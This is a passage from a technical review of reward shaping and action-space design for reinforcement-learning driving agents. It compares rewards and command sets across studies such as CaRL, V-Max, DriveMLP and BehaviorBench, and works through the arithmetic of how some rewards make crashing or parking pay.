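If the potential is zero in the final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the car started, which the policy can't influence, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) points out that a cycle of states therefore never brings a net gain. A car that circles the block loses on the second half of the circle whatever it gained on the first.

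Wiewiora also showed that for Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each action in each state, adding F has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. This equivalence doesn't directly apply to PPO, which doesn't work from a table of such estimates, but the theorem about the best policy doesn't depend on the algorithm.

The dense reward in CommonRoad-RL includes 0.5 points for each metre of progress along the road. Leaving the other dense terms aside, a car that crashes halfway through a 1.2 km drive collects 300 points for progress and loses 50 for the crash, for a total of 250. A car that stays where it is until time runs out gets −10. Even a car that is certain to crash therefore scores higher than one that waits, provided it covers more than 80 m first. Under the sparse reward, waiting scores higher than crashing.

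A potential-based version avoids this. Suppose the potential Φ is 0.5 points for each metre covered so far, ignoring discounting for now. The agent still earns points as it moves forward, but it loses them all on the final step because the potential has to return to zero. The total reward is then −50 for a crash, +50 for arriving and −10 for running out of time, as under the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must be zero at a time limit as well as after a crash or an arrival.

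With discounting, the plain difference between two distances no longer has the required form, because the formula multiplies the new potential by γ. Correcting this can make the signal less helpful. At 30 m/s the car covers 1.2 m per step, which raises Φ by 0.6, but with γ = 0.99 the formula deducts about 1% of the accumulated potential at each step. After about 120 m, the deduction is larger than the gain, and the addition to the reward is negative even when the car drives towards its goal. Standing still gives a slightly lower value, so the ranking is intact, but an agent that has not tried every action may respond to the negative number by stopping. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some misleading signals of this kind. They also found that shifting the potential by a constant can reduce the problem in simple test tasks, although the shift can't apply to the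 final states.

Few of the usual driving terms meet the condition.

| Term | Meets the condition? | Possible effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | Yes, without discounting and if the potential returns to zero at every ending | If a crashed car keeps its points, crashing can beat waiting |
| Speed, at every step | No | Circling pays as well as travelling |
| Distance from the lane centre, at every step | No | The car avoids overtaking or swerving |
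| Bonus for each overtaking manoeuvre | No | The car may drop back and overtake again |
| Penalty for each lane change | No | The car stays behind a lorry or close to a hazard |
| Time, comfort, collisions | No | They change the best policy on purpose |

Time, comfort and collisions are reasonable things to include in a reward because people care about them. Proxies for good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, cause problems because an agent can collect reward for them at the expense of the real goal.

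Some of these terms have a safe counterpart. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding the agent at every step for the value of a quantity with rewarding it for improvements in that quantity. If the quantity were closeness to the lane centre, an improvement-based term would deduct points as the car moved away from the middle of its lane and return them as it reached the middle of the next. Without discounting, the agent would lose no points overall for a complete lane change, whereas a per-step penalty with CommonRoad-RL's coefficient would deduct about 88.

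### Rewards tuned by trial and error

All eight authors who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until their agent drove satisfactorily. Adjusting a reward this way can fit it to the algorithm used to test it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world where the true goal is easy to measure. An agent has 200 steps to move between food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

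Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning. They trained ten agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then repeated this after changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the four comparisons, τ was between 0.04 and 0.12.

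One reward gave the agent 0.1 points when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and deducted 1 point otherwise. In 1,000 further runs per setting, agents trained with this reward had an average true score, summed over all of training, of about 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with γ = 0.99. A driving reward tuned for one time-step length may therefore work poorly at another if γ stays the same.

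Changing the algorithm also changed how the rewards ranked. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings of 107 hand-written rewards under PPO, Q-learning, DDQN and A2C. The rankings for PPO and A2C agreed best, with a τ of 0.25, while those for PPO and DDQN were unrelated, with a τ of −0.04. Random variation between runs pushes τ towards zero, and ten runs per reward may not be enough to average it out, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

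Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to design a reward and choose an algorithm for this task. In 16 cases (53%), the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the true task for at least one placement of food and water. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for the easy placements. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submitted one with a standard version of one of three algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting to the participant's own choice of algorithm or settings.

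Most participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 point for being neither, and negative points for the other two situations. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the 0.3 points add up at every step, even though the ranking looks sensible. A per-step bonus for good lane position carries the same risk.

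The study covers only one toy task, each session lasted an hour, and most of the experts were students, so it doesn't show how strongly driving rewards overfit. But it gives a reason to distrust a comparison in which researchers tune the reward with one algorithm and then use that reward to show that the algorithm beats another.

### When an incorrect reward is still useful

A designer could reply that a reward is only a training tool. If the finished agent drives safely, it may not matter that the reward would also have favoured some reckless drive the agent never found. The agent may even need a lenient crash penalty to learn at all.

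Booth and colleagues partly agree. They recommend writing two reward functions, one to specify the task and one that can be adjusted to help training. The reply then holds if the designers choose and judge the finished policy by the task reward and measure crash rates in situations they did not use for tuning. It is strongest when the training aid is potential-based or is removed before training ends, because the best policy under the training reward is then also the best for the task.

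Few of the surveyed papers separate the terms that reward a style of driving from the true reward, and none of the eight closely studied papers that use such terms does so. Most of the eight compare policies by other measures, such as success rates, which is better than relying on the return. But only three also report the return, so readers often can't tell whether an agent crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing earned a higher return.

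The reply is weaker when a policy is safe only because training never found the reckless driving that would earn a higher reward. A longer run, a better algorithm or a new road may lead the agent to it. *CaRL* reports degenerate policies when training with large batches, so a reward that works at one scale of training can fail at another.

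## What agents learn under simple, detailed and varied rewards

The degenerate policies in *CaRL* came from an experiment with two rewards. One has several terms that describe how the car should drive, and the other gives points only for progress along the route. Which reward produced the better driver depended on how much data went into each policy update.

All the agents in this experiment drive in CARLA and learn with PPO. They receive a bird's-eye image of the road, the route and the other road users, and they choose a steering angle and either throttle or brake. The test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards, such as another car running a red light. The results are driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs unless stated otherwise.

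### Rewarding a style of driving or only progress

The detailed reward comes from Roach, a planner that learned to drive in CARLA in 2021. At every step, hand-written rules work out a desired state for the car, and the reward adds up three terms for being close to it:

- speed: most points at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light and never more than 6 m/s
- position: more points the closer the car is to the desired position
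- orientation: more points the closer its heading is to the desired heading

A route planner also picks the lane, and the episode ends if the car drives 3.5 m away from that lane. The car therefore has to change lanes at fixed points on the route, even if another vehicle is in the way. Roach agents often collided at these points.

*CaRL* gives formulas for a similar reward, its reconstruction of the one for a planner called Think2Drive. The speed term is 1 − |v − v_target| / 7.5, with speeds in m/s. The target speed is 80% of the speed limit and falls to zero as the car approaches a red light, a stop sign or the vehicle ahead.

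The simple reward is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step, so a whole route earns at most 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces these points while the car breaks a rule.

| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| Stay off pavements and oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Keep to the lane centre, except at intersections | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
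| Keep to the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Keep clear of predicted collisions within the next second | 0.5 |
| Keep within six comfort limits | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks more of them |

On a 1 km route, a car at 10 m/s covers 1 m in each 0.1 s step and earns 0.1 points. If it is 4 km/h too fast and halfway between the lane centre and the marking, it earns a quarter of that.

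The episode ends when the agent commits a serious infraction: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, or standing still for more than 90 s. T is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other infractions.

This reward is simple only in that progress is the sole source of points. It has five factors and six ways to end an episode, and it is not sparse, because it gives feedback at every step. A stationary car earns nothing for good lane position.

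The reward fails the preference check of Knox and colleagues because it ranks a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked. Without discounting, the first gets 50 − 1 = 49 points and the second gets 0. CARLA's driving score ranks them in the same order, since half a route with one collision still scores above zero. *CaRL* keeps the penalty T small so that an untrained agent doesn't lose points by starting to drive. A crash lowers the total mainly because the car can't make any more progress.

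Discounting keeps that loss small. The agents learned with γ = 0.99, so a car that earns 0.1 points per step has an expected return of about 10 points. If it can enter a junction now or wait 5 s for a safe gap, waiting reduces the 10 points to about 6.05, and an immediate crash leaves it with −1. Entering now has the higher expected return as long as the crash risk is below (10 − 6.05)/11, or about 36%. The reward contains no term for time, and *CaRL* relies on the discount factor to make the car hurry, which also makes it accept this much risk.

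### Waiting at green lights

Some agents trained with the Roach reward learned to stop at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step, with no risk of a collision. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so an agent that stayed stopped through the green phase could soon earn the full reward again.

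The Think2Drive speed term helps show when waiting at a green light earns more than driving. If the target speed at the green light is 6.7 m/s, standing still earns 0.11 points per step, compared with 1 point at a red light. If the light stays green for 5 s and then turns red for a long time, waiting has a discounted return of about 65, compared with 100 for perfect driving. An agent therefore gains by waiting only if it would average less than 0.65 points per step on the move, as a beginner might because its speed is wrong or crashes cut its drives short.

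This fits the course of training. The example in *CaRL* comes from an agent trained on about 2 million samples, and in many runs the agent later lost the habit. But one fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s once it had passed. *CaRL* suggests that such agents are trying to catch the next red light. The simple reward doesn't encourage this, because waiting doesn't complete any of the route.

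### The ranking depends on the batch size

PPO updates its policy in small steps, and each step averages over a set of samples called a mini-batch. *CaRL* trained agents with both rewards at two mini-batch sizes. The table gives the mean driving score and the standard deviation across training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (detailed) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
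| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the smaller size, the detailed reward was 13 points better, which fits the usual argument that frequent feedback on speed and position helps an agent learn. At the larger size, it was 36 points worse, so a conclusion about the rewards drawn from only one size would have been wrong at the other.

*CaRL* attributes this to the agent getting stuck in a local minimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a much better policy exists. On many routes the agent didn't drive at all. Standing still earned it good position and orientation rewards and lost it only some of the speed reward. To improve, it had to start moving, but a car that can't yet steer loses position and orientation rewards as soon as it moves. Small mini-batches make the updates noisy, and the noise can push a policy out of a local minimum. Larger mini-batches average the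 noise away. *CaRL* calls this explanation a hypothesis and doesn't test it separately.

Part of the collapse may have happened because the agent got fewer updates. With the larger mini-batch, PPO collects four times as much data before each round of updates. If both runs used 10 million samples, as the standard settings suggest, the agent got about 39,000 updates instead of 156,000. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not yet to steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. But fewer updates can't fully explain the collapse, because the agent with the simple reward had equally few and improved by 17 points.

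In the motorway study by Wang and colleagues, a sparse reward beat an untuned dense one, but the comparison used only one training setting. A different setting might have reversed this result too.

### What scaling added

When each reward was used with its better mini-batch size, the agents scored similarly, with 34 points for the detailed reward and 38 for the simple one. The larger benefit of the simple reward is that it works with big mini-batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel. *CaRL* trained on 300 million samples this way, with a mini-batch of 16,384, in a week on eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, averaged over three runs.

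Roach with its original training settings scored 22 on the same test, and Think2Drive, as reconstructed for the comparison, scored 7. The final agent's 42-point lead over Roach is due to more than its reward. Better PPO settings raised Roach from 22 to 33 with its own reward, and the final agent also had a slightly different network, a wider view and 30 times as much data. *CaRL* reports no run with the Roach reward at that scale, so it is unclear how well the detailed reward would have done with small mini-batches and far more training time.

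Lane choice also depended on what the agent saw. The simple reward lets the car pick its own lane, but the agent kept to the planned one when its input image showed the whole planned route. It started choosing lanes when the image showed the route only inside intersections. Together with the wider view, this change cut vehicle collisions by about a third. It also led to more wrong turns, and the driving score fell from 41 to 31 before scaling made up for the loss.

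PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored 73 points, still more than the scaled agent. It completed every route, whereas the agent completed 82% of the distance on average, partly because it missed motorway exits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because PDM-Lite reads the type of each upcoming hazard from the simulator and applies a special rule for it, which no car on a real road could do. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against the agent's 16.4.

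### Adding terms on recorded city traffic

Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, built up a reward in stages and trained agents at each stage. Their agents drive a car with a bicycle model through nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, with the first second replayed and the other vehicles following their recorded paths. They learn with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that, unlike PPO, reuses old experience many times. The rewards per step of 0.1 s are:

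- safety: −1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light
- navigation: the safety reward, plus 0.2 for any progress along the route and −0.6 for being off the route
- behaviour: the navigation reward, plus 0.5 for driving comfortably, up to 0.3 for driving close to the speed limit and −0.6 for exceeding it

(The printed formula for the speed bonus takes the larger of v/v_limit and 1, which would give no reason to speed up below the limit. The description in the text fits the smaller of the two.)

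| | Safety | Navigation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes without a collision, road departure or red-light violation | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Scenes with a collision | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Progress compared with the human driver | 79% | 165% | 200% |
| Comfort score | 57 | 50 | 35 |
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The progress figures are less alarming than they look, since even a plain IDM planner reached 140% on this measure. In some scenes the human hardly moves, so driving a few metres further produces a large percentage.

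The safety reward does not encourage progress, yet the agent trained with it covered 79% of the human driver's distance. This is probably because the replayed vehicles don't react and would hit the agent if it stopped in front of them. In traffic that reacts, standing still would maximize the safety reward.

The navigation reward led to fewer collisions than the safety reward, although it penalises them no more heavily. It is also the riskier of the two by the standards of Knox and colleagues, since a car that makes progress for 4 s and then crashes gets 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 points, while one that stands still gets none. A reward can therefore rank whole drives wrongly without causing crashes in a short scene, where a competent agent can both make progress and stay safe.

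Oddly, comfort was worst under the only reward that includes a term for it. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the comfort signal is difficult to learn and that the stronger incentive to drive fast outweighs it. However, comfort is worth 0.5 points per step, while speed is worth at most 0.3. If the speed incentive did dominate, it was because the agent could earn the speed bonus more easily. The comfort measure also has problems, since the recorded human driver counts as comfortable in only 82% of scenes.

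These differences are much smaller than those in CARLA, and every agent handled at least 96% of the scenes. Each car starts at a human driver's speed and has to survive for eight seconds, so an agent can't learn to stay parked. The ranking may also apply only to SAC. Booth and colleagues found that rewards that worked well with one algorithm often worked poorly with another.

### A recorded drive as the reward

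The Roach reward compares the car with a desired state that hand-written rules supply. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, replace the rules with a human driver. Their agent takes over a car from a nuPlan recording and earns points for staying close to what the driver did:

r = α₃ × exp(−α₁ × δ / (κ + ε)) + (1 − α₃) × exp(−α₂ × |v − v_human|)

Here δ is the distance between the agent's car and the recorded position at the same moment, and κ is the distance the human covered in the last step. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the three α values set how strict each term is and how much it counts. The episode ends with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recording.

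Dividing by κ means that the same position error loses less reward at higher speeds. With steps of 0.1 s and α₁ set to 1 for illustration, an error of half a metre earns 78% of the position reward at 20 m/s, 61% at 10 m/s and 8% at 2 m/s. If the human is waiting at a red light, κ is zero, and a car that stops half a metre away gets almost none of the position reward for the whole wait, although it still earns the full speed reward. Canevaro and colleagues removed parts of the formula one by one and found this scaling particularly important.

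They also trained the same small network in four ways and tested it on Val14, a set of 1118 nuPlan scenarios. The scores below use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the human's commands from recordings | 54 | 32 |
| Learning a reward from recordings (AIRL) | 52 | 59 |
| Copying combined with a safety reward | 77 | 78 |
| Reward for staying close to the recorded drive | 90 | 87 |

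Copying and the distance reward both use the same human drives, so the difference in their results comes from how the agent learns. An agent that copies commands never learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, while an agent trained with the distance reward has to drive, drift off course and find its way back.

Like the Roach reward, the distance reward gives detailed guidance at every step, but the agents trained with it didn't end up standing still. The set-up makes that unlikely, because a car that stops while the human drives on soon falls too far behind, and the episode ends with a penalty.

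On the same scenarios, an agent trained with the simple reward of *CaRL*, which is based on progress and infractions, plus one addition for nuPlan, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic. The agent guided by the human recording scored almost as well in replayed traffic, but about four points lower in IDM traffic, which doesn't follow the recording. The two agents also differ in network and training, so the reward may not fully explain these results.

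An agent rewarded for matching a recorded drive loses points at every step if it safely passes a lorry that the human stayed behind. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that the reward makes sense only in replayed traffic, because once other drivers react to a different manoeuvre, the recording no longer shows what the agent should do.

### What a simple reward leaves out

One agent in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which presents the BehaviorBench test suite, has a much simpler reward than the one in *CaRL*. It gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 points for leaving the road, and loses 0.5 points plus a tenth of its speed in m/s for a collision. It learned by self-play, with the same policy controlling every car in the scene.

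On Val14 with IDM traffic, this agent scored 67, while the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), a rule-based planner, scored 92. At each step, PDM simulates 15 variants of IDM driving, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best.

| Subscore | Agent with the simple reward | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 91 | 98 |
| Time to collision | 63 | 94 |
| Progress | 92 | 90 |
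| Speed limit | 94 | 100 |
| Comfort | 39 | 95 |
| Driving direction | 92 | 100 |

The agent learns the behavior its reward encourages: it makes slightly more progress than PDM and avoids most collisions. Nothing in the reward discourages harsh braking, so comfort is poor. The reward also doesn't penalize near misses, so the agent drives too close to others and loses points on time-to-collision. By nuPlan's weights, this accounts for about 10 points of the gap and discomfort for about 7.

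The agent's readiness to force its way through helps it in difficult scenes. BehaviorBench includes 1,000 scenes selected for dense and complicated traffic. Against IDM traffic, the agent reached its goal in 80% of them. PDM did so in 25%, because it can't change lanes and tends to wait. However, the agent had a higher at-fault collision rate, at 4.0% compared with PDM's 1.7%.

The *CaRL* agent scored 90.6 on the same scenarios, 23 points more than the BehaviorBench agent. *CaRL*'s supposedly simple reward includes factors for speeding, predicted collisions and discomfort, which cover things that nuPlan also scores, and its comfort limits for nuPlan are exactly those of the benchmark. Some of the difference probably comes from this overlap. Some may also come from the traffic, since the *CaRL* agent trained with replayed and IDM vehicles, as in the test, while the BehaviorBench agent trained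 only with copies of itself.

Designers can handle comfort outside the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also tests a combined planner that follows PDM and uses the learned policy only when all 15 of PDM's variants fail. It scored 92.5 on Val14, with a comfort subscore of 92. In BehaviorBench's simulator, the planner tries out the policy's eight most likely commands for one second each and picks the best by a score that includes comfort and lane position. Designers can then change what counts as comfortable without retraining the policy.

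### Training on the benchmark's own formula

A designer can use a benchmark's scoring formula as the reward. *CaRL* did this openly for nuPlan. In its tuned version, the agent earns separate points for time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, with the same weights as in nuPlan's score. Doing poorly on these no longer reduces its points for progress. This agent also trained on a billion samples instead of 500 million.

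| Replayed traffic | Standard reward | Reward copied from nuPlan | Recorded human drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| No at-fault collision | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Progress | 94.4 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
| Comfort | 89.1 | 97.1 | 99.3 |

The tuned agent scored higher than both PDM (92.8) and the human drivers (93.5), but it didn't become better at avoiding collisions. Comfort alone accounts for about 1 of the 2.6 points it gained, and the doubled training may have contributed to the rest. The human score is too low because nuPlan's standard controller follows the recorded path imperfectly. With a more accurate controller, the same human drives score 96.2.

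In preliminary runs in CARLA, the copied reward made driving worse because agents learned to stay parked. A parked car gets full scores for time to collision, speed and comfort, which together make up 11/16 of the reward. In nuPlan, the car is already moving at a human driver's speed when the agent takes over, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so agents soon escape this local optimum during training. *CaRL* recommends the copied reward only for maximising the nuPlan score.

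Even the standard reward needed an adjustment for nuPlan. Each scene lasts 15 s, and a car that had completed its route earned nothing more and had no reason to avoid a crash, so the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. *CaRL* therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for lasting until the end of the scene. A car that stands still now scores more than one that crashes halfway, with 60 points against about 50.

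### One policy for many rewards

All the comparisons so far train a new agent for each reward, so differences in the agents' driving reflect both the reward and how well training went. Reward conditioning largely avoids this problem. The designer samples new reward weights for every episode and includes them in the policy's input. After training, anyone can change the weights and watch how the driving changes. Because the network and its training history stay the same, this is the most direct test of how a reward affects behaviour.

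The idea is older than the large simulators. *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues, 2018) puts an adjustable parameter into the reward and gives the agent its distance from the desired behaviour, so that the behaviour can change without retraining. The reward also ranks its goals, so in a collision only the collision penalty counts, and driving at the desired speed can't offset any of it.

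GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), applied reward conditioning on a far larger scale. One policy controls all the vehicles, each with its own reward weights, so training exposes the policy to many driving styles. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, training lasted ten days and covered 1.6 billion km. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on Val14 with IDM traffic, about the same as the tuned agent in *CaRL*, which scored 93.1 with a thousandth of the samples.

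*CaRL* objects that learning a family of policies may take more data than learning one, and that someone still has to find the reward weights that produce a good driver. That is true, but trying new weights takes a test run instead of another ten days of training.

BehaviorBench uses the same method to produce drivers with different styles. Its conditioned policy was trained with ten settings, drawn at random for each car at the start of an episode. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* then fixed these settings to create an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver. The table shows the settings that matter most here. The last row applies the indifference point from the previous section to a crash at 10 m/s, with 1 point for the goal and no discounting.

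| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below which reaching the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 × speed | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty per step for each comfort limit broken | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Preferred distance from the lane centre | 0 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Crash risk at indifference | 45% | 20% | 20% |

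Each driver was tested on the 1,000 difficult scenes in IDM traffic. The aggressive driver reached its goal most often, had the most collisions and was the least comfortable. The cautious driver reached its goal least often, yet it collided slightly more often than the normal driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes the extra collisions to hesitation, which can create dangerous situations in dense traffic.

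A second test, in which the policy controlled every vehicle, supports the same conclusion. It measured how closely collisions matched those in recorded human traffic, with higher scores being more realistic. The normal setting scored 0.92, the aggressive one 0.88 and the cautious one 0.85.

Another possible explanation lies in the weights. The cautious driver is penalised more than the normal one for discomfort, including that of emergency braking, but both have the same penalty for collisions. To stop from 10 m/s in two seconds, a car has to brake at 5 m/s², which breaks the comfort limit of 3 m/s² for 20 steps. The cautious driver loses 2 points for this and the normal driver loses 1. In a collision at that speed, either driver loses 4 points and misses the 1 point for reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting and the separate limit on jerk, hard braking gives the normal driver a higher expected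 reward when the risk of a crash is above 20%, and the cautious driver only when it is above 40%. The cautious driver also aims for a line half a metre from the lane centre, which can bring it closer to traffic on that side.

The three drivers differ in almost every reward weight, so the results can't show which weight causes the extra collisions. Rerunning the same policy on the same 1,000 scenes, with only the normal driver's comfort penalty raised from 0.05 to 0.1, could help settle this without new training.

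## What the agent is allowed to command

A reward can only rank the drives that the available commands make possible. An untrained agent picks commands more or less at random, so the set of commands also determines how often it finds a useful drive during training.

### Four levels of command

Designers can give the policy full control of the car or leave most of the driving to conventional software. The table shows four common levels of control.

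| Level | The policy decides | Fixed software decides | Errors it prevents | Errors it builds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals and steering | Throttle, brake and steering angle at every step | Nothing | None | Only those due to the range and spacing of the commands |
| Changes to pedals and steering | How quickly to brake, accelerate or steer | The running total, within limits | Sudden jumps between commands | Late full braking or steering |
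| Waypoints or a trajectory | Where the car should be over the next few seconds | Pedals and steering | Jittery steering along the planned path | Deviations from the path |
| Manoeuvres | When to change lane or speed | Path, pedals and steering | Leaving the road through clumsy steering | No response to hazards that need a manoeuvre not on the list |

Even direct control comes in several forms. In their review of work in CARLA, Delavari and colleagues found that continuous policies most often control steering and speed together. Some use one number for both pedals, with negative values for braking. Others use separate numbers for throttle and brake, which lets the policy press both pedals at once. A third group cannot brake and can slow the car only by easing off the throttle.

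A discrete policy chooses its actions from a list. The simulated drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) have 7 accelerations and 13 steering-wheel angles, or 91 combinations. Their hardest braking is 4 m/s², so they need about 24 m to stop from 50 km/h, twice the distance needed at 8 m/s². Many lists are much shorter; Aradi found that most papers use three to nine values each for steering and acceleration, and warned that such coarse steps can cause massive jerk and uncontrollable slips. A kinematic vehicle model can hide the slips because its wheels never lose grip.

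A policy that commands changes in steering can't jump from full left to full right in one step. In *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors* (2021), the agent can change the steering by 0.1 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1, or leave it unchanged. This keeps consecutive steering positions close together, but going from straight ahead to full lock takes ten steps, which is a drawback in an emergency.

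*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trajectories given as a list of future positions from those given as a continuous profile of speed and curvature. A tracking controller then computes the pedal and steering commands. The policy can output a path that the car can't follow. A bend with a radius of 20 m at 15 m/s, for example, needs a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres provide, so the car runs wide. Some planners avoid this by choosing from a set of trajectories that the car can drive. The controller also adds errors, which is why even the recorded human drives lose points on nuPlan.

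One system can use two levels of action. In *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, a policy trained with PPO commands jerk and steering rate. A camera-based planner learns from the policy's drives. It outputs 64 possible trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

At the top level, the policy picks manoeuvres such as "change left" or "faster". *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout* (2023) describes this setup in highway-env, a simple open-source traffic simulator, where each manoeuvre has a duration and a sequence of basic actions. If the policy has to wait for the sequence to finish, it can't abandon a lane change when the gap closes. The policy also can't move half a metre sideways within its lane to avoid an open car door, unless the designer has included that as a manoeuvre.

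### A jerk limit lengthens the braking distance

Wang and colleagues' discrete agent commands one of three jerk levels, which change its acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s² per step. If the tyres allow braking at 8 m/s², the agent needs 20 steps, or 0.8 s, to go from zero acceleration to full braking, whereas the baseline agent needs only one step.

At 30 m/s, the baseline car stops after 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 m. The discrete agent's car travels 23.1 m while its braking builds up, and slows only to 26.8 m/s. It then needs another 26.8² / (2 × 8) = 44.9 m, so it stops after about 68 m. When it passes the point where the baseline car stopped, it is still moving at almost 14 m/s (49 km/h).

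The jerk limit also makes swerving slower. A point mass whose acceleration is limited to 8 m/s² needs at least 1.3 s to move one 3.5 m lane sideways and end up driving straight again, or at least 2.2 s with the jerk limit. The agents therefore differ in what their cars can physically do as well as in how they search for a good policy.

Neither car is very realistic. Going from coasting to full braking in a single step means a jerk of 200 m/s³, but real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. A designer who wants discrete commands without a long delay could allow larger jerks, but with only three levels this would also make gentle braking coarser.

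The two agents nevertheless had similar collision rates. Perhaps few of the recorded motorway scenes required emergency braking, or perhaps the discrete agent learned to keep a longer gap to make up for its slower brakes. Comparing the agents' following distances and hardest braking could distinguish between these explanations.

### Masked and reduced steering commands

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether an agent learns better with fewer commands. They trained PPO agents for 4 million steps in one CARLA town, with the same reward and network but nine sets of commands. Each command combines a steering value with a throttle of 0 or 0.2, and none includes braking.

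One action set uses a mask, which gives forbidden commands zero probability before the policy chooses. If the steering is at 0.1, the masked agent can choose −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Other agents either choose from a fixed list of steering values or choose how much to change the current value.

Delavari and colleagues tested the five most promising agents five times on each of 11 routes. The table combines the results from different types of route.

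| Steering commands | Choices per step | Training steps to reach the target reward | Drives completed | Average deviation from the lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: any value from −0.5 to 0.5 | 22 | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 | 0.20 |
| Masked: within 0.2 of the current value | Up to 10 | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 | 0.11 |
| Fixed: −0.2 to 0.2 | 10 | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 | 0.15 |
| Relative: change by up to 0.2, limits ±0.5 | Up to 10 | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 | 0.17 |
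| Relative: change by up to 0.2, limits ±1 | Up to 10 | 1.66 million | 20 of 55 | 0.33 |

The full, masked and fixed agents completed the same number of drives. The masked agent stayed closest to the lane centre but needed almost twice as much training as the fixed one. Delavari and colleagues recommend masking partly for its learning speed, although the masked agent was the slowest of the five to reach the target.

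The range of the choices mattered more than their number. Four of the agents had about ten choices per step, yet completed anywhere from 20 to 43 drives. With limits of ±1, all three types of agent that Delavari and colleagues tried (full, masked and relative) learned less steadily and ended with lower rewards than with limits of ±0.5. Two agents with only three steering values also did poorly, probably because they could not steer finely or sharply enough.

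An agent with wider limits can in principle drive as well as one with narrower limits, because it doesn't have to use the extra commands. If it drives worse, training failed to find a policy that was available to it. Removing commands, however, can rule out the best policy. The fixed agent completed the long training route every time with steering values of at most 0.2, so that route never needed sharper steering. The agent might still fail on a road with a hairpin bend.

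The differences between the agents are less certain than they would be with 55 independent drives. The trained agents always take the most probable command, so repeating a route adds little information. The full, masked and fixed agents seem to have completed seven of the 11 routes every time and failed the other four every time. Delavari and colleagues also don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, so chance may explain some of the differences.

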